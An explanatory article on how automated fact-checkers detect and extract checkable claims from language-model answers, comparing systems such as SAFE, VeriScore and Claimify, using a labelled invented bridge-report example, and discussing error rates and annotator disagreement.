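# How automated fact-checkers misclassify what counts as a checkable claim

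## How a fact-checker decides what to check

An automated fact-checker is a program that takes a text, usually the output of a language model, and estimates how much of it the available evidence supports. Developers use such programs to compare models, filter answers before a user sees them, and build training data. In the common design, the program breaks the text into short statements, looks for evidence on each one, and reports the share that the evidence supports.

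A claim is a statement that a text presents as true, and a checkable claim is one specific enough that evidence could show it to be true or false. A typical answer also contains headings, dates, advice, opinions and apologies. The claim detector is the part of the fact-checker that decides which text contains checkable claims, and it may be a separate program or one line of a prompt. Its mistakes, called boundary errors, are about whether a piece of text is a checkable claim or what exactly it claims. Some produce a spurious claim, which is one that the text did not make or that nobody could check. Others produce a missed claim, which is a checkable claim that the text states or implies but that never reaches the checking stage.

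Even a few of these errors can matter. OpenAI charted hallucination rates for five of its models on prompts from two public factuality benchmarks, and several of the rates were at or below 1%. When the rate is about 1%, one spurious claim per hundred roughly doubles it if the fact-checker finds no support for that claim. If a developer then uses the rate as an oversight signal to train, filter, approve or audit a model, the error affects the result.

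### An invented answer and its source

The following answer is invented. A user has asked a language model to summarise a report about a bridge, and the model has replied:

> This is a summary of the Harwick bridge report, updated 3 May 2026. The bridge opened in 1931 and carries 40,000 vehicles a day. Corrosion may have weakened two cables. The engineer Ana Ruiz said the bridge 'is safe for another decade' [1]. After the city stopped inspections in 2019, repairs were delayed. I could not find the cost of repairs.

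The source report is also invented. It gives the same opening year and traffic figure, and it confirms that repairs were late. It states that weakened cables cannot be ruled out. It quotes Ruiz but disagrees with her, and it states that inspections never stopped. It gives no update date or cost.

### From text to score

The program starts by splitting the text, normally into sentences, and this step can affect the result. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a commercial service for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from documents that a search has fetched. The service treats each sentence as one claim and counts it as grounded only if the given source documents support all of it. In Google's own example, "It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet" counts as ungrounded, even though Winslet did star in *Titanic*. The Harwick sentence about inspections and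 repairs also makes two statements, only one of which matches the report.

Systems with a separate detection step run it next. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, describe one such system, Claimify. A language model reads each sentence in context and picks one of three outcomes: the sentence has no verifiable content, it is verifiable as it stands, or it is mixed and needs rewriting so that only the verifiable part remains. For example, a sentence about a neutron star spinning at "mind blowing speeds" of up to 600 rotations per second loses the adjective and keeps the number. Claimify then checks for ambiguity. If readers would probably not agree on what a sentence means, Claimify drops the whole sentence, including any parts that were clear. This approach is deliberately cautious, so it misses some claims.

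Other systems use the same prompt to detect checkable claims and list them. The prompt in *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) defines a claim as "an assertion that could be true or false" and adds "Prefer recall over precision", which in effect tells the model that an extra claim is better than a missing one. The prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) leans toward precision. It has the model select content before splitting it, and allows the model to stop early with the answer "No verifiable claim" or "Cannot be decontextualized".

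*WildClaims* (Joko, Amirshahi and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the wording matters. It ran two published extraction methods over the same 3,000 real ChatGPT conversations, using GPT-4.1 for both. Oddly, the method designed to keep only verifiable claims returned 90,797 claims, while the other returned 31,108. The first method found at least one claim in 79% of the conversations and the second in 45%, so they disagreed on whether there was anything to check in at least a third of the conversations. These counts do not show which method was right, but a score computed from one list could differ greatly from a score computed from the other.

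Claim extraction then rewrites the detected text as short statements that a program can check separately. Each has to make sense on its own, so "It carries 40,000 vehicles a day" becomes "The Harwick bridge carries 40,000 vehicles a day." Leaving out context can change the verdict. Microsoft's *Claimify*, a plain-language account of the system, gives the example of a sentence about the World Trade Organization supporting trade barriers when member countries have broken their obligations. If the sentence were shortened to "The World Trade Organization has supported trade barriers", the claim would probably be rated false, because there is plenty of evidence that the organisation tries to lower trade barriers.

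Splitting has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson show that a claim that California and New York banned plastic bags could be divided until it yields "California exists". Such fragments are true and easy to support, and each adds to the count. Some designers therefore set a limit. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) allows at most four claims per sentence or ten per answer, whichever is smaller. The seven-sentence Harwick answer would get up to ten claims, but so would a forty-sentence answer, much of which would go unchecked.

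For each extracted claim, the program retrieves evidence from a fixed set of documents or a search engine. The verifier then compares the claim with the evidence and returns a verdict. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) had people do the verifier's job on 320 extracted claims, using search results as evidence. The annotators found 176 claims supported, 9 contradicted and 135 inconclusive. The inconclusive claims nearly always had some part with no evidence for or against it. Because contradictions were so rare, Song and colleagues merged them with the inconclusive cases into one category, "unsupported".

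In that sample, "unsupported" meant "no sufficient evidence found" about fifteen times as often as it meant "contradicted", although the word sounds like "wrong". This merger matters for boundary errors because a spurious claim, such as a stray date or a remark about the answer itself, often has no evidence anywhere and so is put in the same category as a fabrication.

The last step is arithmetic. In its usual form the grounding score is

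grounding score = supported claims ÷ extracted claims.

The claim detector affects both numbers. Designers vary the formula, mostly in how they handle awkward cases. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) uses an evaluation verifier with three verdicts and leaves claims with the verdict "Not known" out of the percentage, which reduces the effect of text for which no evidence exists. Song and colleagues combine the ratio with a measure of recall, so a short answer with two well-supported claims no longer gets full marks. If an answer has S supported claims out of C extracted ones, its precision is P = S/C and its recall is R = min(S/K, 1), where K is the median number of claims extracted from answers in the same domain. The answer's score is 2PR/(P + R), or zero if no claims are supported.

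### FActScore and SAFE

The design comes largely from *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023). *FActScore* splits answers into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information. It uses a unit smaller than the sentence because about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences in the paper's sample mixed supported and unsupported information. An answer's score is the fraction of its atomic facts that a chosen knowledge source supports, and a model's score is the average over the prompts it answers. The score measures support from the chosen source rather than truth, because sources conflict and users trust different ones.

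Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind the formula: whether the source supports a fact is not debatable, every fact counts equally, and the source does not contradict itself. They tested the score on biographies, with Wikipedia as the source, because biographies consist of specific and objective statements. It was therefore reasonable to turn the whole text of each biography into facts and check them all. The method had no separate step for deciding whether a sentence was checkable.

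Even biographies include statements that are not clearly checkable facts. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported facts from PerplexityAI, a model with a search engine attached. Five were subjective statements, often copied from Wikipedia. One was the remark that a person's life "is not well-documented", which is closer to a comment on the search than to a biographical fact.

The human annotators could also label a fact as irrelevant to the prompt, meaning it ought to be removed before checking. But the published scores for the three models, 42.5%, 58.3% and 71.5%, can be reproduced only by keeping those facts in the denominator. Excluding them raises the scores to about 49.5%, 64.5% and 85.4%, based on the same published shares. The increase is largest, at about 14 points, for PerplexityAI, which often copied search results that had little to do with the question.

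SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, followed in 2024. Jerry Wei and colleagues built it for questions on 38 topics and replaced the fixed source with a search engine. According to Song and colleagues, SAFE reuses FActScore's extraction prompt almost unchanged and adds two steps. A language model rewrites each claim to replace vague references such as "he", which a search engine can't resolve, and a model checks whether the claim is relevant enough to the question to be worth verifying.

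Neither addition tests whether a claim is checkable. Song and colleagues object mainly that both systems treat every statement as something that can plausibly be proven true or false. When their annotators compared SAFE's output with that of their own method, they found "3.2 is a number" and "I am 1000% better" among the claims SAFE had extracted. The relevance check did remove some material of this kind, though more or less by accident. In a trial on five texts, it discarded 11% of 211 claims. Of those discarded, 58% were relevant, and the rest were tautologies or not claims at all.

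The amount of checkable content varies widely between kinds of text. Song and colleagues used an extractor instructed to keep only verifiable claims, and obtained 2.31 claims per sentence from GPT-4's continuations of non-fiction books but only 0.03 per sentence from its short stories. A pipeline that treats everything as checkable and extracts it all will work tolerably on the books but produce nonsense from the stories. Most chatbot answers fall somewhere between the two.

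The basic 2023 design is still in use. *OpenFActScore* (2025) keeps its two steps, generating the facts and validating them, and its three assumptions. *Stick to What You Know* (August 2026) uses the same approach both to evaluate models and to build their training data, though it does specify that the extracted claims should be "verifiable".

### What "checkable" does not mean

Whether a claim is checkable depends on its content and its specificity. *AFaCTA* (Ni, Shi and colleagues, 2024) calls a statement verifiable if it gives a fact-checker enough detail to know what evidence to look for. By that standard, "MIT is a good university" is less verifiable than a statement that MIT is among the best universities in a named ranking. Checkability is therefore a matter of degree, and a yes-or-no detector has to set a threshold.

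A false claim can still be checkable, such as "The Battle of Hastings occurred in 1065." If a detector skipped implausible statements, or an extractor corrected them, the fact-checker would miss the errors it is meant to find. The prompt in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* therefore instructs the model to copy claims as they stand, however implausible or self-contradictory, so that the verifier does not test a corrected paraphrase.

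A statement is grounded if the supplied documents support it, even if it is false. Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* gives the example of a medical summary that names the patient as Kevin when the source says Jane. The tool flags the name and can replace it with Jane. If the source were wrong, the tool would replace a correct name with an incorrect one, so Microsoft tells users to make sure their sources are accurate and up to date. It is at least as common for a true statement to be ungrounded because the supplied documents don't contain it.

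A sentence can be checkable without being relevant to the question. In their guidelines, Metropolitansky and Larson told human annotators to ignore relevance, and also to ignore whether a sentence has a citation. For example, a sentence about the Nile is irrelevant in an answer about the Eiffel Tower, but a fact-checker can still check it in an atlas.

The distinction researchers blur most often is between claims that can be checked and claims that are worth checking. Joko and colleagues give "Cows drink water" as an assertion that nobody needs to verify. Human annotators in their study judged 40 of 100 claims from one extractor worth checking, and 64 of 100 from the other. Ni and colleagues treat the two properties as independent and show cases of each without the other. A tweet accusing Democrats and the media of using the coronavirus to scare people was labelled check-worthy in an existing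 dataset, although no evidence could establish that intention. Another, reporting that Italy's prime minister had announced a national lockdown, was labelled not check-worthy, although it could be checked in a minute. Whether a claim is worth checking depends on the audience and the politics of the moment, so a program cannot determine it from the sentence alone.

Some labelling schemes, such as the one in *An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings* (2025), have separate labels for "not worth checking" and "not a factual proposition". The second typically applies to questions and speech acts. A detector with a single "skip" label loses this distinction, so anyone who later audits its decisions cannot tell whether it skipped a sentence because the claim was not worth checking or because the sentence made no factual claim.

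The survey *Claim Detection for Automated Fact-checking* (2024) notes that whether a claim can be settled depends largely on the available evidence, but that detection tasks often ignore this and look only for claims about the real world. This seems right, since a detector works before evidence is retrieved. However, a correctly detected claim can still come back unsupported because the evidence doesn't exist.

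### Supplied documents and the open web

Fact-checkers look for evidence in different places, and where they look affects which errors about what is checkable cause problems. Google's and Microsoft's services compare an answer only with documents that the developer supplies. SAFE and Song and colleagues' VeriScore search the web. According to *HalluLens* (2025), search suits a test of factuality against current information, whereas a test of whether a model departs from its training data needs a fixed reference.

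When a program checks text against supplied documents, the scope of the evidence is fixed, so vague wording matters less. FActScore could extract "His notable film credits include The Game" without resolving the pronoun, because it checked each biography against one Wikipedia article. Text about anything other than the documents' subject matter is harder to check. For example, a report written earlier cannot contain the date on which a model updated its summary. Google's service partly handles this with a flag, "grounding check required", which it sets to false for sentences like "Here is what I found." It also accepts labels such as author and title with each source text, so "Wikipedia cites that Toronto is the capital of Ontario" counts as grounded if the source's author label is Wikipedia. Without the label, the service would have no evidence that the claim came from Wikipedia.

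On the web the scope is almost unlimited, so every claim has to include its own context. A search for "The bridge opened in 1931" would turn up several bridges. Metropolitansky and Larson describe a subtler case, in which "John Smith supports government regulations" comes from a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles. The claim is understandable on its own, but a search might find Smith opposing regulation of health care. The verifier would then reject the claim because it is broader than the original sentence.

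More evidence does not guarantee a verdict. Song and colleagues tried to settle by hand 15 claims that their annotators had marked inconclusive. They confirmed one by opening the full web pages behind the search results. Two were too vague to check. Further searching on the other 12 produced a weak contradiction of a single claim. Some of these were ordinary factual statements, such as one about how a battery behaves as it discharges, so empty text let in by the extractor explains only part of the difficulty at most.

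### Where a detector could go wrong on the Harwick answer

The opening year and the traffic figure are easy because both are specific statements about the bridge that only need a name in place of "the bridge" and "it". Two reasonable detectors could disagree about some part of each of the other five sentences.

A detector that responds to dates and names may extract the claim "The report was updated on 3 May 2026" from the heading "Summary of the Harwick bridge report, updated 3 May 2026". But it is unclear whether the report or the summary was updated on that date.

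The word "may" in the sentence about corrosion is a hedge, a word or phrase that weakens the writer's commitment. An extractor that drops it produces "Corrosion has weakened two cables", a stronger statement than the original. A detector can also make the opposite mistake and discard the sentence as speculation. The guidelines in Metropolitansky and Larson's study list "AI could lead to advancements in healthcare" as speculation with no verifiable claim. A program following them might discard the sentence about the cables too, although an engineer can inspect those two cables.

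The sentence about Ruiz is difficult because of its attribution, the part that assigns a statement to someone else. The answer claims that Ruiz said the bridge is safe, not that the bridge is safe. The report quotes her and disagrees, so it supports the first claim and contradicts the second. A detector can also ignore the "[1]" as punctuation or read it as a claim that source 1 contains the quotation.

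The inspections appear only in a subordinate clause. The main clause is about late repairs, so a detector that focuses on it will miss the one statement in the answer that the report flatly contradicts. The word "after" may also suggest that the lapse in inspections caused the delay, but it is hard to tell from the sentence alone whether the answer claims this or only leaves the reader to infer it.

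Metropolitansky and Larson instruct annotators that a remark about being unable to find something is not a verifiable factual claim, which rules out the model's remark that it could not find the cost of repairs. Under the definition in *To Call or Not to Call*, that remark could well be a claim, since it is true or false that the model failed to find a figure. A poor extractor might turn the remark into "The cost of repairs is unknown", which is a claim about the bridge that the answer never made.

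## How claim detectors work and how often they err

Published claim detectors differ mainly in how much text they leave out. Some turn nearly every sentence into claims, including sentences that make none. Others skip anything that does not plainly describe an event or a fact, so they miss real claims. The best evidence on how often each error happens comes from one study, in which Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with five other systems on the same answers.

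### Extracting everything: SAFE and DnD

SAFE and DnD have no detection step. DnD, which Miriam Wanner and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses one prompt to split a sentence into claims and add the context each claim needs. SAFE does this in two prompts. Neither system has instructions for a sentence without factual claims. The underlying language model sometimes extracted nothing anyway, but DnD produced claims from 96.5% of sentences and SAFE from 98.7% when Metropolitansky and Larson ran the two systems.

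These systems also tend to split text too finely. In an example from Song and colleagues, SAFE extracted four overlapping claims about Longwood House: that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best Napoleonic museums, and one of the best in the world. The first is trivial and the last two are largely a matter of taste, yet each counts as much towards the score as a date or a name.

### Voting on each sentence: AFaCTA

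Ni and colleagues designed AFaCTA to help people label political speeches, so it only classifies sentences and leaves extraction to other programs. A language model considers each sentence in three ways:

- It answers directly whether the sentence contains verifiable information.
- It separates the objective content from the subjective, pulls out the factual part, and explains whether that part is verifiable before answering.
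- It argues that the sentence is verifiable, then argues that it is not, and judges between the two arguments.

The model judges the debate twice, with the arguments in opposite orders, because language models tend to favour an argument because of where it appears. The first two answers count for one vote each and the two debate verdicts for half a vote each. A sentence with more than 1.5 of the 3 votes counts as a factual claim.

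The second way of asking helps with sentences that mix facts and opinions. In one speech, a governor thanks the legislature for standing with the administration by funding a project. The funding is a matter of record, so the sentence contains a factual claim under Ni and colleagues' definition, even though nobody can verify the gratitude.

Using GPT-4, AFaCTA correctly classified 86.3% of 816 sentences from four speeches that US state governors gave in 2022. Calling every sentence a checkable claim would have scored 64%. The two experts who labelled the speeches averaged 92.8%, but the comparison favours them because they first labelled the sentences separately and then agreed on the final labels used for scoring.

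The vote count was a good guide to reliability. Accuracy was 98.5% on the 49% of sentences where all votes agreed and 74.6% on the rest. Asking GPT-4 the direct question eleven times was much less useful, since only 84.2% of its unanimous answers were right. A model that misclassifies a sentence apparently tends to repeat the error unless the prompt changes how it analyzes the sentence.

The kind of error also depended on the model. When GPT-4's votes were unanimous but wrong, it had sometimes labeled a sentence a claim because of a minor or implied detail, and sometimes missed a claim for lack of context. About 97% of GPT-3.5's unanimous errors were missed claims. GPT-3.5 sometimes rejected a sentence as too vague to verify, citing a need for more "specific details", even when the sentence was specific enough.

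A similar classifier, Factcheck-GPT, sorts sentences into factual claims, opinions, non-claims such as questions, and everything else. It classifies each sentence without using the surrounding text.

### Filtering inside the prompt: VeriScore

VeriScore detects and extracts claims in the same prompt. Song and colleagues based the prompt on a definition from linguistics, in which verifiable claims "describe a single event or state with all necessary modifiers", such as times and places, that help identify things in the real world. An event is a change of state, as in "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993", while a state is a condition that holds, such as Westborough being a town in Massachusetts.

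The model receives one sentence at a time, along with up to three sentences before it and one after. It returns either a list of claims or the answer "No verifiable claim". The model is meant to ignore advice, fiction and subjective opinions, and its prompt includes worked examples.

Song and colleagues had three raters compare VeriScore's claim lists with SAFE's on 120 texts, which included encyclopedia articles, Reddit posts and chatbot answers. The raters chose whichever list had more verifiable and less unverifiable content. They preferred SAFE's list in 26 of 360 judgements, and only slightly in 19 of those. All three agreed on 99 of the 120 texts.

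VeriScore clearly won this comparison, but Song and colleagues ran SAFE without its relevance check to save time and money, and that check would have removed some of SAFE's worst claims. The preference for VeriScore's lists also doesn't show how many claims they missed, which could be many.

The definition is also hard to apply. Song and colleagues call it a working definition and give an example it does not settle: a sentence saying that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship solidified his reputation as one of the best martial artists in the world. The sentence could describe a single state, or it could describe one event (the victory) and two states (the solidifying and the reputation). A search might confirm the victory and the reputation without confirming that one led to the other.

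Song and colleagues also produced their main results with a different version of VeriScore from the one the raters judged. The raters saw claims from GPT-4 and Claude 3. To cut costs, Song and colleagues then trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, to imitate GPT-4's extraction, and used it to score 16 language models. In a sample of 300 pairs of claims from the two extractors, 43.7% were identical. Many of the others were probably close paraphrases, since the wording overlapped heavily, but the raters never compared the small model with SAFE.

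### Selecting first: Claimify

Claimify has a separate step for each decision. The first step, selection, keeps only the verifiable part of a sentence. The model judges each sentence three times, with five sentences of context on either side, and the sentence moves on only if at least two of the runs find verifiable content. The context matters most in lists. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a bullet point that reads "Investing in renewable energy sources", which could be advice or a description of something a company has done. Usually only the line that introduces the list makes this clear, and in a long list that line may be more than five sentences away.

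The disambiguation step discards sentences with no clear single meaning, and the last step splits the remaining sentences into claims. It puts any context it adds in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". The brackets help anyone auditing the output, because inferred words are more likely to be wrong than words taken from the answer.

### Precision, recall and specificity

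Three measures describe how well a detector picks out sentences that contain checkable claims:

precision = correctly flagged sentences ÷ all flagged sentences

recall = correctly flagged sentences ÷ all sentences with a claim

specificity = correctly skipped sentences ÷ all sentences without a claim

A detector with low specificity flags many sentences that contain no claim, and one with low recall misses many real claims. Suppose human labelers find a claim in four of the six sentences in the Harwick answer, all except the opening line and the final remark about repair costs. A detector that flags all six has a recall of 100%, a precision of 67% and a specificity of zero. A detector that skips those two sentences but also rejects the one about corrosion as speculation has a precision and specificity of 100% and a recall of 75%.

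Precision can be misleading because it depends on how many of a text's sentences contain claims. If 95% of the sentences in a biography do, a detector that flags every sentence has 95% precision but zero specificity. The problem becomes obvious when the same detector runs on a chatbot answer full of advice and flags all of the advice as claims.

A verifier cannot check a claim that it never receives, so the detector's recall limits which errors it can catch. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026), the extractor produced a usable claim about a crystal's space group (a description of its symmetry) in only 54% of cases. Even a perfect verifier could not have caught space group errors in the other 46%.

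All of these measures score whole sentences, so a detector gets full credit for flagging the right sentence even if it then extracts the wrong claims from it. Metropolitansky and Larson illustrate the problem with the sentence "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes". One method extracts the claims that the flag is iconic and that it has numerous stars and stripes, while another extracts the claims that it has 50 stars and that it has 13 stripes. Both methods get the same sentence-level score because both found a claim in a sentence that contains one.

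Their alternative, element-level coverage, breaks the sentence into pieces of information and checks which of them appear in the extracted claims. The flag sentence has two verifiable elements, the number of stars and the number of stripes, and one unverifiable element, "iconic". The first method includes the unverifiable element and misses both verifiable ones, so its precision, recall and specificity are all zero. The second method scores 100% on all three.

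A method gets credit for a verifiable element even if its claims only imply it, but it is penalised for an unverifiable element only if a claim states it outright. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a sentence that says survival rates tripled after a drug was approved, and that this highlights the power of modern medicine. A method that extracts only the survival figure may still suggest the second idea to a reader, but it would be unfair to penalise it as if it had stated that idea.

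### Results of the Claimify study

The study split 396 Microsoft Copilot answers into 6,490 sentences. Copilot had written the answers from web search results, on a wide range of topics. Three annotators familiar with language processing, one of them an author of the study, marked whether each sentence contained a verifiable factual claim. The results cover 5,900 of these sentences, 63% of which contained a claim.

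The study has two versions, a preprint and a longer paper from the 2025 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). Both report the same sentence-level rates when GPT-4o runs every system, although the ACL version labels specificity as recall for unverifiable sentences. The last two columns of the table below apply these rates to 1,000 sentences, of which 630 contain a claim.

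| System | Precision | Recall | Specificity | Wrongly flagged per 1,000 | Missed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DnD | 63.5% | 99.6% | 2.7% | 360 | 3 |
| SAFE | 64.3% | 99.5% | 6.5% | 346 | 3 |
| Factcheck-GPT | 79.0% | 96.1% | 56.5% | 161 | 25 |
| AFaCTA | 79.9% | 94.5% | 59.8% | 149 | 35 |
| Claimify | 93.2% | 93.9% | 88.3% | 43 | 38 |
| VeriScore | 98.2% | 67.8% | 97.9% | 8 | 203 |

Detectors lower in the table wrongly flag fewer sentences but miss more that contain claims. DnD and SAFE flagged almost every sentence that contained no claim. VeriScore flagged very few of those but skipped about a third of the sentences that did contain one, a weakness that the comparison with SAFE could not have revealed. Claimify made the fewest errors overall, split almost evenly between the two kinds. A better detector can therefore reduce one kind of error without a matching increase in the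 other.

The usual summary statistic, F1, combines precision and recall into one number and hides much of this. In the preprint, Metropolitansky and Larson report similar F1 scores for DnD (77.5%) and VeriScore (80.2%). But a program that flagged every sentence would get about 77%, because most of the sentences contain claims. The ACL version instead reports macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for sentences with and without claims. DnD falls to 41.4%, while VeriScore gets 78.9% and Claimify 91.2%. A developer choosing a detector should ask for specificity or macro F1, since ordinary F1 gives no credit for correctly skipping a sentence.

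The systems that extract everything do worse when scored on elements rather than sentences. SAFE flagged 99.5% of the sentences that contained a claim, but its claims covered only 87.4% of the verifiable elements, about the same as Claimify's 87.6%. It also let in far more unverifiable material, with a specificity of 26.2% compared with Claimify's 88.8%. DnD covered more of the verifiable elements, at 92.2%, but its specificity was 19.5%. VeriScore's recall fell further, to 56.1%.

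These element-level figures are somewhat less reliable than the sentence-level ones, because GPT-4o identified the elements and decided which were verifiable. Metropolitansky and Larson then kept only the 81% of sentences where GPT-4o's labels were consistent with the human ones, which probably removed many of the hardest cases. They manually checked 80 of the remaining sentences, found that the elements met all their criteria in 76, and disagreed with only 25 of 806 labels for coverage.

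Some spurious claims had no basis in the answer. Another prompt tested whether each claim followed from its source sentence and the surrounding text, and 10.9% of DnD's claims, or about 3,000, did not. The figure was 3.4% for SAFE and about 1% for Claimify and VeriScore. The most common causes were outside knowledge and bad inferences. In one case, the answer mentioned the Curiosity rover and the extractor added that it belonged to NASA. The addition was true, but if it had been false, the fact-checker would have attributed the extractor's error to the answer.

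Metropolitansky and Larson also tested Claimify with parts removed. Without selection, its element-level macro F1 fell from 83.7% to 54.4%, slightly below DnD and SAFE. When selection only accepted or rejected whole sentences, without rewriting the mixed ones, the score was 74.7%. So most of the benefit comes from deciding whether a sentence contains anything checkable before extracting claims from it, and rewriting the mixed sentences adds another nine points.

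The ACL version repeats the element-level test with two more models from 2024, and Claimify's lead over VeriScore almost disappears:

| Model | Claimify | VeriScore | DnD | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.7% | 62.5% | 56.2% | 57.3% |
| Mistral Large | 74.9% | 74.8% | 55.6% | 53.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.7% | 76.6% | 53.9% | 53.9% |

When another model replaces GPT-4o, VeriScore's macro F1 rises by 12 to 14 points and Claimify's falls by seven to nine. VeriScore's extreme caution seems to have come partly from how GPT-4o responded to its prompt, though macro F1 does not show how far its recall recovered or its specificity fell. VeriScore also became less faithful with Mistral Large, where about a fifth of its claims did not follow from the text.

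The advantage of filtering is more consistent across models. Claimify and VeriScore, which filter claims, both beat DnD and SAFE with all three models. The error rates in the first table each apply to a specific prompt and model, so a developer who changes the model should measure them again.

### How annotators disagree

All the sentence-level figures depend on human labels, which are not easy to assign. Metropolitansky and Larson measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The three annotators reached only 0.44 in the first practice round. After discussing their disagreements, they reached 0.54 in the second round and 0.72 in the final one. Agreement was 0.86 on the 82% of final sentences where both of the sentence's annotators were confident.

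About 63% of the sentences contain a claim, so an alpha of 0.44 means that two annotators disagreed on roughly one sentence in four, and an alpha of 0.72 means that they disagreed on about one in eight. Claimify differed from the final labels on about one sentence in twelve. It therefore matched the labels more closely than the annotators matched each other, although its score covers a slightly easier set of sentences.

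This is possible because one person, the author, settled the disputes, so the labels are not simply the annotators' average opinion. Two annotators labelled each sentence in the final round. In two of the three groups of answers, the author was one of them, and the author's label prevailed when they disagreed. In the third group, the author reviewed and decided the disagreements. The other two annotators had no part in building Claimify, which helps, but the author did, and the author's judgement determined the reference label for every disputed sentence in that round.

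Metropolitansky and Larson's study measures how well each system follows a particular set of written rules. Those rules treat a sentence that only introduces a list as containing no claim. They also exclude advice and speculation, and excluding speculation has some consequences for hedged statements. The reasons in Claimify's output for rejecting sentences closely follow the same categories. AFaCTA starts from the same basic definition of a factual claim, which Metropolitansky and Larson took from Ni and colleagues. VeriScore uses its own definition based on events and states, and SAFE and DnD have no rule for sentences without claims.

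VeriScore's low recall may be partly due to the guidelines counting a sentence as containing a claim if any part of it is verifiable, even a part mentioned in passing. For example, "John, the CEO of Company X, is a notable example of strong leadership" qualifies because someone could check whether John is the CEO. A system that looks for a sentence's main event or state could reasonably classify this sentence as only an opinion, which is an error under these labels.

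Other designers use similar but not identical rules. Those in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* also exclude introductions, advice and statements that information is missing, and they add headings and summaries. The prompt in *To Call or Not to Call* favors extra claims over missing ones, so it would accept much of what these rules exclude. Each detector would lose points if scored by the other's rules.

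Annotators disagree across teams and kinds of text. In the study by Ni and colleagues, two doctoral students who knew the research on claim detection labelled sentences independently. Their Cohen's kappa, another measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.69 on political speeches and 0.58 on tweets about COVID-19. They mostly disagreed about whether an ambiguous statement was specific enough to verify. When specialists differ this often, a gap of two or three points between detectors' scores may reflect how someone labelled the borderline cases.

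Metropolitansky and Larson also excluded from the sentence-level evaluation the roughly 8% of sentences that were fragments, questions, lines that introduce a list, or entries in a list of references. They removed any sentence that Claimify had discarded as ambiguous, too. This was reasonable for comparing the systems on proper sentences. But SAFE and DnD extracted claims from so much of the full set that they must have done so from many of the removed lines. The published specificity figures do not count those mistakes, so a developer whose answers contain many reference lists may see worse results.

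### Evidence from newer models

No one appears to have repeated this sentence-level comparison with 2026 models, although researchers still use the older systems. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) scored summaries with SAFE and VeriScore, running both on GPT-5.4 with their original prompts. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), Amatya, Setty and colleagues used VeriScore to compare five methods of training models to be more factual. They criticise the metric mainly for crediting supported claims that are irrelevant to the question.

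Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) came closest to a replication in *TriQua*, where they ran VeriScore with five newer open models, including versions of Qwen3.5 and GLM-5. They compared its scores with human scores for 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. The correlation was between 0.88 and 0.89 with every model, and the average error was about nine percentage points. This suggests that newer models have made VeriScore fairly stable on biographies. However, almost everything in a biography is meant as a fact, so the test gives a detector few chances to flag something it should have skipped.

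Other recent work concentrates on how to split sentences into claims. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) checks whether each extracted claim makes a single assertion, whether names and numbers are preserved, and whether any claims repeat each other. It does not check whether the original sentence made a checkable claim, so a system could pass all three tests after splitting one opinion into two smaller ones.

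Manual checks on factual text have found few errors. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors checked 410 claims from 15 answers, drawn from biographies and from a science and geography dataset. They found one claim that misstated the answer and three that were missing. *VetScore* (2026), which deals with veterinary questions, checked 120 passages and found problems in 11, most of them minor. The extractor had left nothing out, and only one of the problems involved uninformative claims. These samples are small, but they suggest that detection is close to solved for text made up mostly of plain factual statements.

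*Inductive Claims Extraction at Scale* (2026) compared a language model's output with the claims people had written down from a sample of tweets about a US election. The model found 190 of the 338 claims, or 56%, even counting partial matches. This task is harder than finding facts in a biography, because tweets are short and often rely on readers to fill in what the writer means. The standard also differs, because people wrote the reference claims in their own words instead of marking sentences. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a detector that works on encyclopedic text will work elsewhere.

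Some newer systems don't discard text at the detection stage. The benchmark *DEER* (2025), which evaluates long research reports, extracts all the claims and then sorts them into types. Three types need outside evidence. The others include remarks on the report's structure and statements that no evidence could support. An auditor can then see which claims the system skipped and change that decision. According to the benchmark's own analysis, about 91% of the verifiable claims reach the verification stage.

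Better models will still depend on written rules. *Do Companies Deliver on Their IPO Claims?* (2026) compared the promises that language models extracted from companies' share-offering documents with those people had identified. Its list of error types includes "inconsistent claim criteria", for cases where a model follows its extraction instructions correctly but returns something that the human labels leave out. An exhaustive set of labels might show how common such cases are, but according to *PaperTrail* (2026), which extracts claims from research papers, no dataset yet lists every individual claim in a text. An extracted claim that matches nothing in the reference set may therefore be spurious, or it may be a real claim that the annotators did not write down.

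## Metadata, headings and remarks about the answer itself

Some of the text in an answer only organises it or addresses the reader. Titles, labels, list introductions, greetings, disclaimers and advice mostly contain nothing that evidence could confirm, but an extractor can still turn them into claims. The verifier then finds no support for them, and the answer gets a lower score because of its formatting or polite remarks.

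### How layout becomes a claim

The error often starts when a program reduces a formatted answer to plain text, which removes the size and spacing that show which words are a heading and which are a button. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), an audit of the AI-written summaries that appear above Google's search results, reproduces one summary about the 2026 NFL Draft as the audit's software captured it. A label runs into the next sentence ("How to Watch:The draft will be broadcast on"), and the text ends with a string of channel names that aren't part of any sentence.

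Next, the program has to split this text into sentences. Common splitting software relies on punctuation, so it can treat a whole bulleted list as one sentence. Metropolitansky and Larson avoided this by splitting at line breaks first. That works for lists, but it also passes each heading to the extractor as if it were a sentence.

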